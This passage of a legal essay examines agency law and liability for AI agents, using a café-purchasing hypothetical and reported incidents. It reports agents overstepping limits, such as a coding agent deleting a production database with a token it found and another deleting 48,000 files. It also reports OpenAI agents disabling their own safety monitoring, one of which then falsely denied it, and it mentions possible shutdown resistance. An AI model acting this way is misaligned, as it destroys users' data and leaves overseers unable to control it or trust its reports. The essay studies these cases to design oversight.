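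PocketOS could consider claims against Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, each of which could blame the others or PocketOS itself. The accounts conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted, which would matter in court. Crane says they could not, so a token he had created to manage web addresses could also delete live data. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS contributed to its loss by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it, although Railway's design made that mistake easy.

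Crane also published what he calls a confession, in which the agent, when asked, listed the safety rules it had broken. It is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model generated it afterwards in reply to an accusing question. The record of commands is much better evidence. An account from Carlo would also be worth more than the agent's text, because he could be liable if it were false.

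The rental firms might in turn claim against PocketOS, with which they had contracts. If German law applied and an employee had carelessly deleted the database, section 278 would attribute the employee's fault to the company. Because an AI agent deleted it, PocketOS could try to show that it had not been careless itself, but the token would make this difficult.

A user's claim against a provider usually begins with the contract. Suppose Anna's agent offered a setting for maximum order size, she set it to €2,000, and the agent exceeded it. The product would have failed to do what the provider promised. If she had only typed the limit into a chat, the provider could reply that it never promised the agent would always follow instructions. Crane faces a version of this problem, because the Cursor documentation he quotes states that its guardrails "can stop" destructive actions, which is weaker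 than stating that they will.

A customer with a good claim against the provider may still recover little, because business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over a recent period, often a year, and exclude lost profits. If Anna pays €20 a month, a one-year cap would limit her recovery to €240. She would lose €2,600 on Bruno's beans after reselling the surplus, so she would bear €2,360 herself, whereas Carlo might have owed her the full amount.

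The law limits such caps in some places. German courts often refuse to enforce them in standard terms, even between businesses, if they cover gross negligence or undermine the contract's essential duties. American courts generally enforce caps between businesses. The new Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, but only for the losses it covers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If those had been family photographs on a computer in the EU, and the new rules had applied, the owner might have had a claim for a defective product that no contract could exclude. If they had been business records, the owner would have had to rely on the contract and national law.

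Gabison and Xian expect providers and users to divide the risk by contract, because providers cannot foresee every use of their software. A large company can negotiate, but Anna can only accept the standard terms or choose another agent with similar ones. Gabison and Xian also discuss the theory that liability should fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, and PocketOS's case supports applying it to infrastructure firms as well as AI companies. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used did not. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for that interface. Railway could make that change once for all its customers, whereas each of them would otherwise have had to find and secure every token an agent might reach.

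## Authorization limits and oversight

Railway's change limited what an agent could destroy, regardless of who would have been liable for the loss. When Anna sets up her agent, she similarly decides what it can access and spend, whether sellers can see its limits, how she can stop it, whether it may bring in other software, and what record it leaves. Agency law has a rule on each of these points, but a setting that restrains the software does not always change what Anna owes.

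### What the software can reach

A human agent's authority depends on what the principal has told him and what he can reasonably infer from it. With software, Anna can also use a *scoped credential*, a digital key that works only for certain functions. If the key lets her agent read Bruno's price list but not place orders, the agent cannot use it to buy anything, however badly it misreads her instructions. If the agent ordered beans by some other route, Anna could also point to the key's limits as some evidence that she was using the agent only to compare prices.

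Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software architecture can constrain an agent better than the law constrains a person. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for ways to prevent them through engineering. Their main example is the *application programming interface* (API), a set of rules for how one program may request something from another. A language model by itself only produces text, so to buy something it has to call an API that somebody has made available to it, in the right format and with valid credentials. The API rejects a request made with the wrong key, whereas a human agent can ignore his instructions despite the risk of a lawsuit.

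In one example, a historian called Marla asks her agent to buy anything on an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price two competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. It places the order, but Marla's card company declines the charge and the shop's system reports a failed purchase. For ordinary purchases, she can ask her bank to alert her to any charge above $250, and she can dispute a charge afterwards.

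The example is less reassuring for smaller sums. If Marla's credit limit is $20,000, a $15,000 book purchase goes through, because the limit reflects what the bank thinks she can repay, not what she wants to spend on a book. The purchase in the example also fails only because the shop takes payment before it accepts an order. If Bruno ships on invoice, Anna's card issuer can decline the payment and she still owes him the money.

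Desai and Riedl also say that an agent can't buy from a shop that refuses to cooperate, which is true if the shop sells only through an API. But some agents read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard as a person would. One of them, OpenClaw, can run any command that its user could type, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that it gets around the barrier of not knowing a service's API. Such agents still face the login and the payment check, which are useful but much less specific than a key that permits only one kind of order.

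### Limits the seller cannot see

A perfect technical block would protect Anna, since no seller would receive an order above €2,000. Her legal position matters when the block fails or the agent finds a way around it, because she can then use the limit only as an argument against Bruno.

A user's argument that an AI agent exceeded its authority is usually weak if the seller could not see the limit. The limit is irrelevant under the tool theory, which treats the agent's acts as the user's own, and apparent authority generally protects a seller who had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. Roman law likewise required a notice limiting a shop manager's authority to be posted where customers could read it.

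A limit can therefore stop the agent, inform the seller, or both, and common technical measures differ in which they do. An instruction typed into a chat may stop the agent, but Bruno doesn't see it. A card that declines large payments reliably stops them, but Bruno may learn of the limit too late. A statement in the order that the agent may spend at most €2,000 doesn't stop the agent from spending more, but it protects Anna if the agent does. If a hidden limit works 99 times in 100, she is fully exposed the hundredth time, when she needs the limit to have legal effect.

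Desai and Riedl note that the law cannot ensure that a third party knows how far an agent's authority extends. It relies on the agent's candor and fear of liability. This problem is easier to fix with software than with human agents, because a computer system can refuse to process an order until the seller has received that information. They add that the standard theory of software agents leaves out third parties, so engineers have to build in this check deliberately.

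### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's authorization in signed files called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs a basket listing the items and their price, and the user then signs the same basket. If the user will be absent, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The card network and the bank receive another mandate showing that an agent took part. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published a month later, the agent signs its messages so that a shop can tell a registered shopping agent from an anonymous bot.

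A digital signature proves that whoever controlled the key approved this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Anna herself was holding the phone. If Carlo, her human buyer, signed with his own key, the signature does not prove that he could bind the café. Nor does it show that the agent understood what she meant by "good beans". *Law at the Speed of AI* argues more generally that current protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

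Even so, a signed mandate would have changed the café case. Suppose Anna had signed one limiting the agent to €20 a kilo and €2,000 an order, and Bruno's system had received it with the €9,000 order. A program could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the order's price and total with those limits, and Bruno could not then claim to have believed that the agent had authority. But the mandate has to reach Bruno. If only Anna's bank receives it, the bank can block the payment, but Bruno gets no warning.

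If Anna wants to keep her price limit private, her wallet provider could answer only yes or no when a seller asks whether an order is within the mandate. Bruno would learn that €24 is too much but not what she would accept, unless he asked repeatedly. If he knows that her limit lies between €16 and €24, in steps of 50 cents, he can find it with five well-chosen questions. To prevent this, the provider would have to answer only one question per order or treat each question as a binding offer from the seller.

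A user who signs a particular basket at a confirmation step has made the purchase herself, whatever limits she set earlier. The step protects her only if she reads what she signs. German courts generally don't let someone avoid a document for mistake if she signed it unread, so a user who approves 375 kg by reflex may be worse off than one who never saw the order. A wallet that requires her approval for every bag of sugar encourages that reflex. It would be better to require approval only for large orders or unusual sellers, and to show the quantity and total prominently.

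### Filling gaps in instructions

No set of limits covers everything, so the law lets agents infer some of their authority. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant whose employer gives him a document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had *implied authority* to do so. The test is whether he reasonably believed that his employer consented, and the tight deadline and lack of instructions about cost made that belief reasonable.

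Kolt considers a vague instruction: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It doesn't specify the platform, the products or the acceptable sales methods. The Restatement of Agency requires a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Kolt reports a proposal to train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But each question takes time the user hoped to save by delegating.

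In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents inferred far more authority than they had been given. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

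An agent's implied authority covers acts that are necessary or incidental to its task, but it does not extend to weakening a monitor, even if that would make the task easier to finish. The principal's right of control is part of the definition of agency. An employee whose boss tells him to get a job done cannot reasonably conclude that he may switch off the system she uses to check on him. The Roman jurist Paul's reading of a slave's general permission supports the same conclusion, because he took it to cover only what the master would have allowed if asked. Whether the agent was merely persistent or was hiding something affects how to repair it, but not whether it had authority.

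Systems should be designed so that an agent's authority to change its own monitoring does not depend on interpretation. Credentials issued for ordinary tasks should not include that power, and a person should have to grant it separately. Where interpretation is unavoidable, the agent could by default ask before doing anything that the user cannot reverse or that reduces the user's control. It would then ask before signing a two-year supply contract, but not before choosing an expensive courier.

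Desai and Riedl also see a gap in how developers train these systems. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, but these goals omit the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes. An agent could be helpful in that sense and still favor a shop that pays its provider. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest to the training goals. This seems worthwhile, but it can't replace a legal duty on the provider, because the provider has the conflict of interest and also controls the training.

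### Withdrawing authority

A principal can revoke an agent's authority. For Anna, this means cancelling her agent's credentials, which may take only seconds. Revocation does not undo contracts the agent has already made, and stopping halfway can be costly. If the agent has booked non-refundable flights for a trade fair but not yet a hotel, Anna may have to book the hotel herself at a higher price. Kolt warns that the losses from shutting an agent down can be a serious obstacle to doing so in high-stakes settings, and that some future agents may be able to resist shutdown.

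Sellers also have to find out when an agent's authority has been revoked. Under section 172 of the German Civil Code, a person to whom a representative shows a written authority can rely on it until the representative returns the document or the principal has it declared void. It is doubtful whether a digital file counts as such a document, but a digitally signed mandate makes the problem worse because copies may remain after the file is returned.

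One solution is to make mandates expire quickly. If Anna signs one for thirty days and revokes it on the fifth, it will still look valid for another twenty-five days to a seller who checks only the file. If each mandate lasts an hour and her wallet renews it automatically for as long as she wants, a revoked mandate will look valid for at most an hour. Another solution is an online register that a seller's software checks before accepting an order. Sellers should bear the risk of skipping that check when it is quick and the mandate includes the register's address. If the register is down and Bruno has done all he reasonably can, Anna should bear the risk, like the shopkeeper whose notice had washed off in the rain.

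### Agents that bring in other agents

Anna's agent might pass part of its job to another agent, such as one that specialises in freight. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, as Kolt explains, an agent may appoint a *subagent* only if he reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that she consents, or if an emergency prevents him from reaching her. He is then responsible to her for what the subagent does. Civil law also restricts delegation. Section 664 of the German code presumes that a person who has accepted a mandate may not transfer it to someone else. Article 1994 of the French code makes him responsible for a substitute he had no power to appoint, and lets the principal sue the substitute directly.

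All of these rules depend on the first agent being a person who can pay, so they are much less effective when it is software. Anna cannot hold her agent responsible for choosing a bad freight agent. The French direct action is the most promising model because the freight agent probably has its own provider, and Anna could claim against that firm without first proving a contract with it. A court would have to extend article 1994 by analogy, since neither agent is a person.

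A ban on sub-agents would help Anna against her own provider, but not necessarily against sellers. Ulpian held a ship's operator liable for a substitute shipmaster even when the operator had forbidden substitution, because customers could not know about the ban. A modern seller could find out about a ban if the freight agent had to show the whole chain of authorizations, from Anna to her agent to the freight agent.

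Each agent in that chain should have narrower authority than the one before. If Anna's agent copies its credentials to three sub-agents, which buy beans, milk and cups, each can place an order for €2,000, and together they can spend €6,000 from an account that holds €5,000. Her agent should instead divide the €5,000 among them, giving the bean buyer €2,000 and the others €1,500 each. Revoking the first agent's authority has to revoke the sub-agents' authority too, because cancelling its key does little if they hold keys of their own that still work.

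Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human user as well. Reporting to the user is safer, because an error in the first agent could otherwise hide errors in the agents below it. But three sub-agents that each send Anna a daily report would give her nearly 1,100 reports a year to read. It would be sensible to send her only the exceptions and keep the rest in a log.

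### When the website objects

A website may object to an agent even when Anna has permitted its actions. A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has tested whether the user's permission is enough. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant logs into shoppers' Amazon accounts, looks at products and starts purchases. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking statute, which covers intentional access to a computer without authorization.

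An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have voluntarily given that company their login details. A company that keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the hacking law.

Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the result depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon,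 with the assistant's help, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 10 September the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling favors Perplexity, but it does not make the shopper's permission count as Amazon's. The court decided who accesses the website but did not decide whether that person may use an agent. In a footnote, it stated that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The injunction was only preliminary, so the case continues in the lower court.

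The ruling may even shift some of the risk to shoppers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The judges read the statute narrowly partly because Amazon's theory might expose users to criminal liability. A claim for breach of the terms of service would be less serious than criminal liability, but shoppers who had never read those terms might still be surprised to lose their accounts.

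A provider's legal responsibility may also depend on where its agent's browser runs. If the browser runs in the provider's data centre, the provider's computers contact Amazon directly, and the reasoning about Comet does not obviously apply. Goldman expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users, and thinks a provider could cross some undefined line and become the one legally responsible. Courts could therefore treat two agents differently even if they seem identical to a shopper.

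If Bruno's website forbids orders by agents, Anna's signed mandate proves only that she consented. Bruno could reject the order, or perhaps rely on his terms to cancel it. If his own system recognised the agent and accepted the order anyway, he would have trouble arguing that he never agreed. That argument would be stronger if the agent had posed as a human customer. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore help both sides, because a seller that knowingly accepts an agent's order has little ground to object later.

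### Watching fast and opaque systems

Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent work less well when the agent is software. A bonus or a fine gives software no motive. Programming it to seek its own profit could make things worse by creating the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which incentives do little to correct. For example, a customer-service agent may invent an answer to an unfamiliar question.

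Monitoring also becomes less effective when an agent makes more decisions than a person can review. Anna can quickly check three bean orders a week. If an agent ran an online shop for her and repriced 500 products every hour, it would make 12,000 decisions a day, and at ten seconds each she would need more than 33 hours to review them. Some decisions are also hard to judge even with plenty of time. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, and people may become too lax once these monitors are in place.

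Desai and Riedl find this inconsistent, because Kolt first recommends technical tools for monitoring and then doubts that monitoring can work. The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. A program can check every order against a €2,000 limit, however fast the orders come, but no program can reliably tell whether an agent has treated suppliers fairly or chosen a sensible business strategy. Desai and Riedl are therefore largely right about purchases like Anna's, while Kolt's doubts are more justified for an agent that runs a whole business. A user who wants close control should give the agent tasks whose limits she can express as numbers or lists.

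Records are useful in both situations. A human agent must keep accounts and show them to the principal. Software cannot owe that duty, but as Kolt notes, developers can design it to record its activities automatically, in far more detail than Carlo could remember. A log should include the instructions and limits in force at the time, what the agent told the seller, any approvals, any sub-agents, and the time of any revocation. With such a log, a court could decide most of the questions in the café case.

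The agent should not keep the log itself. Kolt points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and one of OpenAI's agents denied something it had done. Records from the wallet, the bank and the seller's server are better evidence because the agent cannot edit them. Kolt also discusses a proposal for agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent took part in a transaction. An identifier would help Bruno more if it also led to Anna, because he needs someone he can sue.

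### The cost of knowing

Under several Roman and modern rules, a person who knows more is liable for more. A Roman master who knew about his slave's trade lost his priority over the trade's other creditors. A master who knew of a slave's wrong and could have stopped it could no longer hand over the slave instead of paying. In German law, a user who knowingly lets her agent exceed its authority may be bound because she tolerated it. Each rule seems fair by itself, but together they could give users a reason not to check what their agents are doing.

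Suppose Anna's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing €3,000 of damage to an outsider, and the law makes her pay €1,000 if she knew nothing and the full €3,000 if she had seen warning signs. If she never reads the agent's alerts, she expects to pay €100 a year. If she reads them, she prevents half of the accidents, but in the other half she has seen a warning and reacted too slowly, so she expects to pay €150. Supervising the agent cuts the expected damage from €300 to €150 but raises her expected payment by half, not counting the time she spends.

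The simplest correction is to make the amount she owes independent of what she knew. If she has to pay €3,000 either way, ignoring the agent costs her €300 a year on average and supervising it costs €150. This is the best rule for outsiders, who also receive full compensation. It would be harsh on a user who could not have prevented the accident, which is one reason to let her recover from the provider.

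Where the law still requires knowledge, it can be enough that the principal should have known. German apparent authority already covers a principal who could have discovered the agent's conduct with proper care. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes a similar approach to negligence, arguing that, because of published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys an agent knows or ought to know that this kind of harm can occur. On this view, company directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not know staff were using agents without approval.

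A duty to know everything in the logs would go too far, since nobody can read them all. Anna should have to respond to clear alerts and look into repeated complaints, and the provider should have to make sure that serious problems trigger an alert. The law can also reward supervision. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer escapes liability by proving that she selected and supervised her helper with care. If courts extended that section to software, a user could rely on good logs to prove her care. But the victim would then go without compensation, which makes the defence hard to justify for large companies that run thousands of agents.

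Providers face the same problem on a larger scale. A firm that looks for failures and publishes them gives claimants evidence against it, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that do not. Requiring all providers to report serious incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Legislation can also require supervision regardless of who is liable. Under article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the business or public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs it controls for at least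 six months.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Most shopping agents, including the one that buys Anna's beans, fall outside the high-risk category. If she used an agent to screen applicants for a job in the café, it would probably be high-risk, and she would have to assign a suitable person to oversee it. Bruno might also be covered if his software decided whether an individual customer was creditworthy enough to pay by invoice. A person who uses an agent for purely private purposes has no duties under article 26.

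For the systems it covers, the Act makes failing to supervise a breach, which removes much of the advantage of not monitoring an agent. It does not determine whether an order binds the user or who compensates a victim, although a court might treat a breach as evidence of negligence. Kolt's doubts about human monitors also apply here. A manager can reconsider a rejected job application, but a person with a stop button can do little when an agent completes a harmful act in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS. For such acts, a system that makes the agent wait for approval, or that delays deletions as Railway's now does, provides better oversight than a person watching a screen.
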